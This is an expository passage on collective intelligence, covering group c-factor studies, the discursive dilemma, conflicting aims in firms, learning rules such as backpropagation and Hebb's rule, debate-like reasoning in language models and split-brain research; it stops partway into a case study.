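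Group members do not seem to need to meet in person for a general factor to appear. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, one factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text. But a group's score on this factor, *c*, only compares it with other groups, so the group with the highest *c* in a study could still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

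Researchers also disagree about whether the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They suggested that part of the pattern might come from groups that made little effort, since such groups would do badly on everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

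Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University describes the first as about twice as important as the second. If that is right, some groups could improve a good deal by reorganising, without recruiting anyone or finding a faster way to communicate.

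In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Only 7 of the 19 samples were independent. Across 857 groups, the correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task was 0.26, about half of what Woolley had first reported for checkers. Group members' average intelligence had almost no correlation with performance in the studies that measured both, but three earlier reviews of research on groups had put that correlation at 0.28.

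These figures do not show whether *c* measures anything beyond the members' own abilities. *High-performing teams* cites work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If their result is typical, *c* mostly measures individual intelligence. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, propose instead that it reflects three related group abilities: memory, attention and reasoning. Their model fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

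## Consistency: whether a group can be one agent

A system counts as one agent only if its judgements and choices are consistent with each other. A group that pools its answers well on single questions can still contradict itself when the questions are connected. This can happen even when its members have shared everything they know, though Newell thought that groups are inconsistent because people cannot share everything.

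### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss this case, which they take from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The judges vote as follows:

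| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority holds that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, yet finds him not liable, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*, and it can arise in any group that votes on both its decisions and the reasons for them. The votes can be months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September not to cut anything else.

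Adding judges can make a contradiction more likely. Suppose the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, and each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each point. A judge then has only a 36 per cent chance of being right on both and finding him liable. A court of three contradicts itself in about 12 per cent of such cases and a court of 101 in about 96 per cent, because in the larger court a majority nearly always accepts each point while most judges reject at least one.

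### The theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules will not work. They assume that each member has an opinion on every question, never contradicts themselves and accepts whatever follows from their opinions. The group's judgements have to meet the same standard. They then set three conditions for the rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's:

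- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the rule treats all claims alike, so if the same members accept two claims, the group accepts both or neither.

If a group must judge two separate claims and whether both are true, no rule that meets all three conditions can always give the group consistent judgements on every question.

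The judges' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many members accept it. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these claims are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Accepting none is also inconsistent, because rejecting "not both true" commits the group to both claims, and it does not accept either. The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding pairs in which one member accepts both claims and the other rejects both. In a group with an even number, members can split equally over a claim, and the group must then accept both the claim and its negation or neither.

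More bandwidth would not remove the problem, because the rule already starts from a complete list of everyone's opinions. In List and Pettit's second example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. After discussion, each worker accepts a different two of these points. A majority accepts each point, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice. This can happen even if they know everything about each other's views.

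Communication can help indirectly, by changing people's minds. If the judges disagree because each has read a different part of the case file, they may agree once they have all read the whole file. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing about a claim once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Judges who still disagree after sharing everything must have started from different assumptions or reasoned imperfectly, and faster communication would not change either.

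### Ways out, and what they cost

A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the theorem's requirements. The court could give up systematicity by voting only on the two premises and applying the law to the results, and it would then find the defendant liable. In the example of 101 judges, this method reaches the right verdict about 96 per cent of the time, whereas a direct vote on liability is nearly always wrong.

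But deciding by premises can commit a group to something that most or all of its members oppose. The three workers would lose a pay rise that they all voted to keep. In another case, from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a prisoner is entitled to a retrial if the evidence against him was inadmissible or his confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, but neither ground has a majority, so a court that decides by premises refuses one. Members may also disagree about which questions are the premises.

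A group could also let a chair revise its judgements when they clash, which gives up anonymity. List and Pettit compare this with the authority of company directors, whom shareholders can overrule. Alternatively, the group could accept a claim only if a large enough majority supports it, which for three questions means more than two thirds. Each judgement then has fewer than a third of the members against it, so at least one member agrees with all three, and they must be consistent because hers are. But the group often reaches no judgement. Our three judges would need to be unanimous, so they could not settle any of the three questions.

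Deliberation gives up universal domain, because it works by reducing the range of opinions that members hold. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that a condition weaker than full agreement is enough. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgements match hers and are just as consistent. The three judges cannot be lined up in this way.

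In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group with a suitable procedure can be an agent in its own right. The group's attitudes still depend on its members' attitudes, but its view on a question isn't settled by their views on that question alone. To predict the court's verdict on liability, an observer has to know how the judges voted on the premises, not just how many of them think the defendant is liable. Pettit calls some organised groups "subjects in their own right", but denies that any higher spirit absorbs their members' minds. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit adds that the group must pursue its goals flexibly, and that its members must go along with an authorised spokesperson or a voice that the group constructs.

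### Ludwig's objection and the case for group cognition

Kirk Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind, but denies that solving problems together is evidence of one. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, he compares joint problem-solving to four people lifting a piano. Each person helps to raise it, and the group is not a fifth lifter. "We solved the crossword" likewise means that each of us contributed to the solution. Ludwig also imagines three people who work on a problem one after another, each for a lifetime, until the last one solves it. None of them could have solved it alone, but only one person was thinking about it at any time.

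His main target is *Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010), which argues that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how they are organised and go beyond the sum of their members' capacities. In one experiment the paper discusses, people in a network had to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Groups found solutions sooner when each person could see only their immediate neighbours' choices. Theiner and colleagues infer that the group's ability does not follow simply from its members' abilities, because if it did, more information should help. They add that anyone who rules out group cognition on principle has to explain why cognition should be confined to one level of organisation.

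Ludwig doesn't rule it out on principle, so he can decline that burden. He objects to their test, which counts a group's process as cognitive if the same process would be cognitive inside a head. If "the same process" means only the same inputs and outputs, the test is wrong, because a giant table of stored answers could match a thinker's replies without thinking. If it also means the same inner workings, we need to know whether those workings are cognitive before we can apply the test, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help.

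Defenders of group cognition have since said more about how groups work internally. In *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, Goldstone and Theiner (2017) describe mechanisms that they find both within and across people. In one, options suppress each other until the most attractive wins. In another, evidence builds up until there is enough for a decision. Ludwig could still ask whether a group that works this way represents anything or only behaves as if it did.

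The philosopher Bryce Huebner sets a stricter standard for group minds. In a review of his 2014 book *Macrocognition*, Tollefsen writes that Huebner sees an individual mind as a kind of corporation, made up of simpler specialised parts. On his view, a group has a mind only if its members do similarly specialised work and combine their results into representations that guide the whole. He excludes organisations that only carry out the plans of a few powerful people, so a group that became consistent by obeying its chair would not qualify. He also excludes stock markets, which just add up their traders' judgements. Huebner thinks few groups come close to his standard, though teams in high-energy physics might. He also thinks a honeybee colony has a minimal mind.

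Huebner also rejects List and Pettit's approach, because if a group's attitudes are fixed by its members' attitudes, the members' attitudes alone seem to cause what the group does. Tollefsen is more optimistic, and suggests that the difficulty may come from the theory of mind Huebner starts with. But even if only the judges have beliefs, a court that decides by premises will not contradict itself in the contract case, and other people can rely on its rulings. Agency in this sense also doesn't require the court to have experiences.

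### Conflicting aims

Members of a group can agree on all the facts and still work against each other because they want different things. Suppose a machine costs a firm 900 dollars to make, and a customer will pay only 800. The sale would lose the firm 100 dollars, but a saleswoman on a 5 per cent commission would earn 40, so she may make the sale even if she knows what the machine cost. If the firm paid her a share of its profits instead, she would turn the customer away. The new pay scheme would change her incentives but not how the firm processes information.

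Better communication can help an employer notice bad sales, but somebody has to care enough to check, and managers have their own aims. This problem can get worse as a firm grows. If 1,000 employees share a firm's profits equally, an employee whose extra hour of work earns the firm 100 dollars receives 10 cents.

Voting does not always produce a coherent set of aims either. Suppose three directors rank three ways of spending the firm's money:

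| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | factory | laboratory | advertising |
| Director 2 | laboratory | advertising | factory |
| Director 3 | advertising | factory | laboratory |

Two of the three prefer the factory to the laboratory, two prefer the laboratory to advertising, and two prefer advertising to the factory. If the firm followed these majorities and paid a small fee for each change of plan, it could keep switching among the three plans until it ran out of money. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings meets a few modest conditions unless one person dictates the result. List and Pettit compare their theorem with Arrow's, though his is about preferences and theirs is about judgements on connected claims.

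### Whether single minds are more consistent

List and Pettit admit that real people seldom have the perfectly consistent opinions that their theorem assumes. Neither a person nor a group could check all their beliefs for hidden contradictions by testing every combination of true and false. A hundred yes-or-no beliefs have about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. There are often shortcuts, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

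People also have conflicting aims. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains temptation by the way the value people place on a reward falls with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. A simple version divides the reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose someone values an evening's drinking at 60 and a clear head the next day at 100. The day before, the drinking is worth 30 to her (60/2) and the clear head about 33 (100/3), so she plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 60 and the clear head only 50 (100/2), so she drinks.

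Ainslie describes this as bargaining between a person's successive selves. She can resist drinking tonight if she treats the choice as a precedent, because she then compares totals over several evenings. Over four evenings, the drinking is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15, or 125, while the clear heads are worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20, or about 128. The selves share a brain and most of their memories, so a lack of bandwidth does not cause their conflict.

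In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky divides the mind into many simple agents that are active at the same time. When a child plays with blocks, one agent builds towers and another knocks them down. If the conflict between them goes on too long, the agent in charge of play loses control, and another, such as the one for eating, takes over. In Minsky's picture, a mind, like a firm, can function without full agreement among its parts.

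Consistency is therefore a matter of degree in both cases. People may still have an advantage over firms, because the parts of a brain live or die together, whereas an employee can prosper while her firm goes bankrupt.

### Copies with the same aims

Imagining a group with no conflicting aims helps show how much of the gap comes from such conflicts. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulated people who could copy themselves as software. He uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A copy made at a moment of peak alertness might do one short job and then accept deletion so that a fresh copy could use its computer for the next. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on short tasks.

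Exact copying would not guarantee shared aims. If the original wants above all to save her own life, each copy will want above all to save its own. Shulman replies that some people already care more about their projects, or about a copy carrying on, than about which particular copy survives. He adds that even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want those selves to care about each other. Experience could still make the copies' values diverge, so they would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much.

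Such a group could act together where ordinary people need courts and contracts. Suppose a company develops a more skilled emulation. If its copies multiplied freely, their wages would fall to the cost of running them, and the company would earn little from developing it. Ordinary companies would rely on patents and copyright to prevent this, but a superorganism could refrain from making too many copies.

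Two hypothetical firms each have 1,000 members, one staffed by ordinary people and the other by copies of one mind with shared aims. In both firms, each member runs on a separate brain or computer, and the telephones are the same. A saleswoman in the ordinary firm sells a machine at a loss to earn her commission, while a copy in her place refuses. Bandwidth and size can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both firms. This part of the gap between groups and single minds depends on what the members want and, in real firms, on how well their incentives align those wants.

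In exchange, the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, as colleagues who think alike do, so the average of a thousand copies' estimates might be little better than one person's estimate. Copies could still disagree if they knew different things. Three copies who had each read a different part of the case file could vote exactly as the three judges did. But copies whose thinking had not yet diverged would probably reach the same verdict once they had all read the whole file, so better communication would be enough to make them consistent as a group, though it isn't enough for ordinary judges.

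## Learning: how a whole adjusts its own connections

A firm staffed by copies of one another with the same aims could still repeat its mistakes if nobody could tell which of its working arrangements had caused them. Brains change the connections between their cells in response to experience. Some biologists and cognitive scientists think that such changes can make any collection of simple parts intelligent, and that every mind is therefore a collective.

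### Every mind as a collective

In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, Watson and Levin (2023) argue that individual and collective intelligence lie on a continuum. They start from the premise that single neurons are not intelligent, so a brain's intelligence must lie in how its neurons are connected, and it must learn by changing those connections. Brains therefore show that a collection of simple parts can think and learn. This reasoning does not depend on the parts being neurons, so other networks could also think and learn if their parts influenced each other in suitable ways.

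Some of their evidence comes from cells outside the brain. About eight cells normally surround each tubule in a newt's kidney. When the cells are much larger than usual, fewer of them form a tubule of the same width, and a single huge cell can form one by bending around on itself. Flatworms called planarians normally have one head, but temporarily changing the electrical signals between a worm's cells can make its severed pieces grow two. When experimenters cut up these two-headed worms, the pieces grow two heads again although their genes have not changed, so the tissue keeps a lasting record of what happened to it.

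Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They find cooperation, competition and consensus in insect colonies, bodies, brains, small groups and cultures, and ask what is left to call individual intelligence. On their account, a human brain is a collective whose parts have become exceptionally interdependent. They count a collective as intelligent if its members' interactions organise them into behaviour that benefits the group. Swarming locusts can meet this standard when they travel to new feeding grounds, even if each is partly trying to avoid being eaten by the locusts behind it. Because locusts can meet it, the standard does not explain why brains can do algebra.

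Watson and Levin conclude that "collectives of the right kind do cognise and learn", and their argument depends mostly on the qualification "of the right kind". Some arrangements of metal can fly, but that is no reason to think a scrapheap almost can. To compare firms with brains, we need to know which arrangements are of the right kind and how a system comes to have one.

Part of Watson and Levin's answer is that the network needs enough depth to respond to combinations. Suppose a shop needs exactly one of its two assistants at the till. If one assistant goes there at random half the time, the other will be right half the time whether or not she goes too, so she cannot tell from her own record which to do. A network can represent the rule by adding one point for each assistant at the till and subtracting two if both are there. The total is 1 when exactly one assistant is present and 0 otherwise.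 The unit that detects "both" is a *hidden unit*, which is neither an input nor the output. Without one, a network that only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot represent the rule, whatever its connection strengths.

The other part of their answer is learning, because somebody or something has to set the strengths.

### How a network finds its faults

A system that learns from its results needs *credit assignment*, a way to work out which parts or connections caused a success or failure. Watson and Levin give the example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever. Muscle cells press the lever and gut cells absorb the food, so no single cell experiences both the action and the reward.

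The process is easiest to follow in an artificial network. Suppose a tiny network estimates taxi fares. The input is 2, for a journey of two kilometres. A connection of strength 0.5 links the input to one hidden unit, which takes the value 2 × 0.5, or 1. A connection of strength 3 links that unit to the output, so the estimate is 1 × 3, or 3 dollars. The actual fare was 5 dollars, so the error is 2 dollars.

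The next step is to calculate how much each connection influences the output. If the connection from the hidden unit were stronger by 0.01, the output would rise by 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. If the connection from the input were stronger by 0.01, the hidden unit's value would rise by 0.02 and the output by 0.02 × 3, or 0.06. Per unit of strength, their influences are 1 and 6. Each connection then changes as follows:

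change = learning rate × error × influence

With a learning rate of 0.01, the connection from the hidden unit rises by 0.02, to 3.02, and the connection from the input rises by 0.12, to 0.62. The new estimate is 2 × 0.62 × 3.02, or about 3.74, so the error falls from 2 to about 1.26. Further rounds would bring the error close to zero.

This method is called *backpropagation* because the calculation works backwards from the error. The correction to the connection from the input depends on the strength of the connection after it. In practice, hidden units usually respond in a more complicated way, which adds another factor to the calculation, but the principle is the same. Every connection gets its own correction, even in a network with a billion of them. Without backpropagation, a programmer could strengthen one connection at a time and rerun the network to see what changed, but that would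 take a billion runs.

### Learning without a teacher

Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything like backpropagation, since nobody has found nerve fibres that carry a separate correction to every connection. Brains can also learn by a simpler rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. When two neurons are active together, the connection between them gets stronger. In a common mathematical version, the change in strength is proportional to the product of the two neurons' activity, so the rule needs no information about whether the result was good.

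Suppose four connected units stand for red, round, crunchy and sweet. Each is +1 if its feature is present and −1 if it is absent. When someone eats an apple, all four units are at +1, and every connection between them rises from 0 to 1. Later, the person sees something red, round and crunchy. The unit for sweet starts at −1 but receives +1 from each of the other three, a total of 3, so it switches to +1. Each of the others receives 1 + 1 − 1, or 1, and stays at +1. The network has recalled that apples are sweet without a central unit controlling the others or any feedback on whether the result was right.

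Watson and Levin argue that groups could learn in this way without a leader. If a member does better by acting when a colleague acts, it has a reason to strengthen the tie between them. The group's ties then come to reflect its past experience, even if every member is selfish. Under some conditions, a network that repeatedly settles into fairly good solutions while slowly learning by Hebb's rule can then find better solutions than any it found before. Watson and Levin concede that these conditions are demanding and that nobody yet knows which natural systems meet them.

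Hebb's rule strengthens connections between parts that are active together, whether or not the result is good. Two colleagues who have lunch together every day may consult each other more and more, even if all their joint projects fail. Brains partly correct for this. Some of their cells release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected, which seems to strengthen recently active connections. This signal is much less specific than the error signals in backpropagation, but it arrives within a second or so and reaches large parts of the brain.

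### Prices, promotions and other signals

Prices are the best-known signals that adjust the connections within a group. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it concerns particular times and places. In one of his examples, a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

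Suppose the price of tin rises from 20 to 25 dollars a kilogram. A can maker who can replace each kilogram with 23 dollars' worth of aluminium will do so, while a solder manufacturer whose best alternative would cost 40 dollars keeps buying tin. The tin goes to the buyers who would find it hardest to replace, without anyone having to collect information about every factory. Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each connection, whereas buyers all see the same price and use their own knowledge to decide how to respond. But prices include only the costs that somebody pays, so tin will be too cheap if a smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage.

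Firms and scientific fields also adjust themselves in other ways:

| Signal | How often it changes | What it singles out | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | many times a second | each connection | the whole network |
| Hebb's rule | within seconds or minutes | each connection | nobody in particular |
| Prices | from seconds to months | one product | buyers and sellers |
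| Promotion and dismissal | every year or so | one person | the managers who decide, and the firm if their aims match |
| Citations | over several years | one publication | authors and readers |
| Memory of who knows what | after any conversation | one person and one subject | whoever needs help |

The entries for groups are rough, but most signals in groups are slower or less specific than those in networks. An employee who makes ten decisions a day makes about 2,200 in a working year, and an annual review may reduce them all to one grade. A citation identifies a specific paper, but it adds one to that paper's count whether the later authors relied on the paper or refuted it. Memory of who knows what is the closest group equivalent of Hebb's rule, since people tend to go back to colleagues who have helped them, but much of this memory disappears when those colleagues leave.

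Groups can trace faults precisely if they put in enough effort. After an air crash, investigators may work backwards from the wreckage to a cracked bolt, and then to the inspection that missed it, which airlines can then change. Such an investigation often takes more than a year, so firms don't run one for every late delivery. Firms can also give their members better information in advance. In a 2025 talk, reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl described Japan's Kaizen system, in which factory workers learned selected facts about the wider production process and used them to improve their own step. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so someone had to guess which facts would matter most.

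Faster and more specific feedback would therefore close part of the gap. But it might not help if members' interests differ from the group's, because an employee who knows what the firm measures can improve the figures instead of the work.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Hayek's argument assumes that local knowledge has to stay with the people who have it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this assumption by turning know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into records that anyone can copy, and by letting a head office process far more information.

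One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Each local manager learns what people in the neighbourhood like, and headquarters can coordinate the cafés. The simplest version of their model has two managers. Let V be the value of a little extra effort by one manager when she and headquarters have the use of her café. If they have the use of both cafés, the same effort is worth λV, where λ is at least 1 and measures the gain from coordination. If she has the use of her café but works without headquarters, it is worth αV, where α is between 0 and 1.

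The model divides the proceeds according to what each person adds to every possible team. The part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then λV/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and V/6 + αV/2 if she owns hers. The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the cafés itself, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds. It can also be better in other cases. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent to guarantee that central ownership is better.

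But the result holds only if the manager's knowledge can move to headquarters. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café it doesn't know how to run, and local ownership is better, as Hayek's argument would suggest. The result also depends on headquarters' processing power. If headquarters can coordinate only K of N similar cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle them all.

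Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. People may remain better at judging rare cases with few records, or at reading a customer's face. A distant computer may respond too slowly, and contracts cannot cover every situation in advance. Laws may require a human decision, or people may prefer one, such as a judge's ruling. Local control may also work better when conditions change quickly.

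Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and managers carried out the plan. A chain run this way is more like a single mind, but largely because its members make fewer decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could also give people less reason to develop their skills. If café managers stop trying new recipes, headquarters will have fewer results to learn from.

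### Debates inside one model

Some AI researchers believe that single models have come to work more like groups. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this reasoning often resembles a debate between people with different personalities and expertise, much as Minsky pictured the mind as a society.

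The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including a close relative of each. Another language model checked the models' written reasoning for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its relative to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. The researchers also tested the judging model on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It attributed 82 per cent of the text to the right person with two speakers, and 69 per cent with four.

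To test whether conversation improves the answers, Kim and colleagues strengthened a pattern of activity inside a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern normally accompanies exclamations such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthening it raised the model's success rate on arithmetic puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. But strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening one unrelated to conversation.

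In another experiment, researchers trained a small model by rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. Its output began to include more self-questioning and more comparison of different approaches, though neither was rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. Early in training, the dialogue model in one pair scored about 38 per cent and the monologue model about 28 per cent. In another pair, later in training, the dialogue model scored 40 per cent and the monologue model 18 per cent.

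One objection is that the conversation may be only a style of writing. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that it is misleading and dangerous to describe such text as thinking. Other experiments show that the quality of the working and the quality of the answer can come apart:

- In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on correct answers with incorrect working could still answer well, though in a further test the incorrect working also made the answers worse.
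- *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models could learn more from machine-written working that ended in a wrong answer than from correct working written by people. Many of the machine-written examples did contain correct steps.
- In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), medical models that had learned to imitate a stronger model's working gave better answers, but the error rate in most kinds of step rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points.

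Kim and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was more conversational on harder problems and that strengthening the "Oh!" pattern improved accuracy. These results make it unlikely that the pattern affects only style. But it may have helped by making the model check its work more often, which a single mind can also do. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the improvement did not come through checking or the three other strategies they counted, though such counts could easily miss some of what the model was doing.

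*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports experiments in which copies of a model debated their answers. Debate produced better answers than a single attempt, but so did letting each copy revise its answer alone. In one comparison, accuracy was 66.7 per cent after revising alone and 60.7 per cent after debate.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a model's reasoning is a conversation within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a conversation. Either way, all the voices use the same network, and rewarding a correct answer adjusts the connections they share. Committee members have separate brains, and praising the committee for a good decision does not change them all in the same useful way. So even if debate helps reasoning models, we can't assume it would help separate thinkers as much.

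### Is intelligence social at every scale?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom are Kim's co-authors, later made a broader claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that human intelligence is already collective and that its great advances came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and law, not from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, but the accounting system worked anyway. The three expect AI to develop as a growing society of people and machines instead of a single giant mind. Weyl argues that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can, although they do not meet Bostrom's stricter definition.

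These claims support the scale view in one respect. If brains consist of unintelligent parts, a group cannot be ruled out as a thinker merely because it has parts. But calling both of them collectives doesn't explain why one engineer can quickly connect two facts that a team may never put together. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) proposes one general principle for intelligence at every level, yet accepts that neurons resolve their differences "nothing like" the way people do. The gap between groups and single minds is therefore no smaller when it is described as a gap between two kinds of collective.

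Falandays and colleagues make the more testable claim that groups and single minds differ in how interdependent their parts are. If they are right, a group should perform more like a single mind as its members come to depend on each other more. But people in a panicking crowd are highly interdependent, and the crowd does not act intelligently, so a group's performance must also depend on which connections its members have and how those connections change.

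Evans and colleagues similarly recommend designing institutions for AI agents as carefully as the agents themselves. They compare such institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. This puts them closer to writers who attribute the gap to organisation than to those who attribute it to scale, because better rules of evidence could improve a court's verdicts without adding jurors or helping them talk faster.

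## Brains that are cut, joined or spread out

If connections separate a single mind from a group, cutting a brain's connections should make it behave more like a group, and connecting two brains should make them behave more like a single mind. Surgeons have cut connections between the halves of some patients' brains to treat epilepsy, and at least one pair of twins has a natural bridge between their brains. Octopuses and bee swarms are also useful comparisons, because an octopus's neurons are spread along its eight arms and a swarm's are spread among thousands of insects.

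### Cutting the corpus callosum

In the most drastic operation of this sort, a surgeon cuts the whole corpus callosum so that seizures cannot spread from one half of the brain to the other. Both halves keep nearly all their neurons, and deeper structures still connect them.

Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga developed the classic tests of these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. The tests rely on the brain's crossed wiring. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere handles the right side and, in most people, is the only one that can speak. A patient holding a comb out of sight in the left hand therefore cannot name it. But when told to use it, the patient will run it through their hair with that hand, as the psychologist Michael Miller explains in Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain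 science* (2025).

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, JW, who saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun. He had both pieces of information in his own head but did not combine them, much like the two engineers who each know half of what is wrong with a rocket.

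The separated halves also have some of the advantages of a group. In an experiment by Luck and colleagues, split-brain patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the shapes were divided equally between the two sides as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the shapes were divided. In another experiment, split-brain patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, but people with intact brains could not.

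Outside the laboratory, the patients seem ordinary and say they feel unchanged. In their review *Split-Brain*, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) disagree among themselves about how to explain this, but they accept that the operation causes a broad, though incomplete, loss of integration. For example, most patients cannot say whether pictures on the left and right are the same, but they can tell whether two sloping lines would meet if extended across the middle.

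*Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), by Yair Pinto and his colleagues, is the main challenge to the classic account. The two patients they tested could not compare objects across the two sides, as expected. But both could report that something had appeared, and where, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. They also recognised objects far more often than chance. On the classic account, they should not have been able to report objects on the left with the right hand or aloud. Pinto concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two independent perceivers.

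Volz and colleagues reply that the patients' answers do not require a single controller. In their reading of the data, a patient could say where an object on the "wrong" side was, but not what it was. A position takes only a few bits to describe, and these could pass between the hemispheres in several ways. Deeper structures may carry them, and each hemisphere has some control over both arms. One hemisphere may also learn to give the other hints, such as tiny eye movements, which researchers call *cross-cueing*. A patient called LB could name any number from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, and picking one of those eight numbers takes three bits. He took longer for larger numbers, and said that he counted silently until one stood out.

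Pinto also thinks that very little information crosses between the hemispheres, "perhaps 1 bit per second", as he puts it in Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*. More recently, Miller's group gave some newer patients a computerised version of Pinto's task while tracking their eye movements. Their abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) reports no sign of unified control but gives no figures. In the same session, de Haan gave a talk defending Pinto's findings.

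Both sides of the debate describe a split brain as having two capable halves that coordinate well when sharing a few bits of information is enough, but badly when they need to combine what they see. How many conscious subjects the brain contains is a separate question from what it can do.

### What one centimetre of fibres can do

Researchers long assumed that a partial cut would cause partial problems, depending on which fibres remained. A patient known as BT gave them an unusual chance to test this. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but had to stop with about a centimetre left intact at the back, because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

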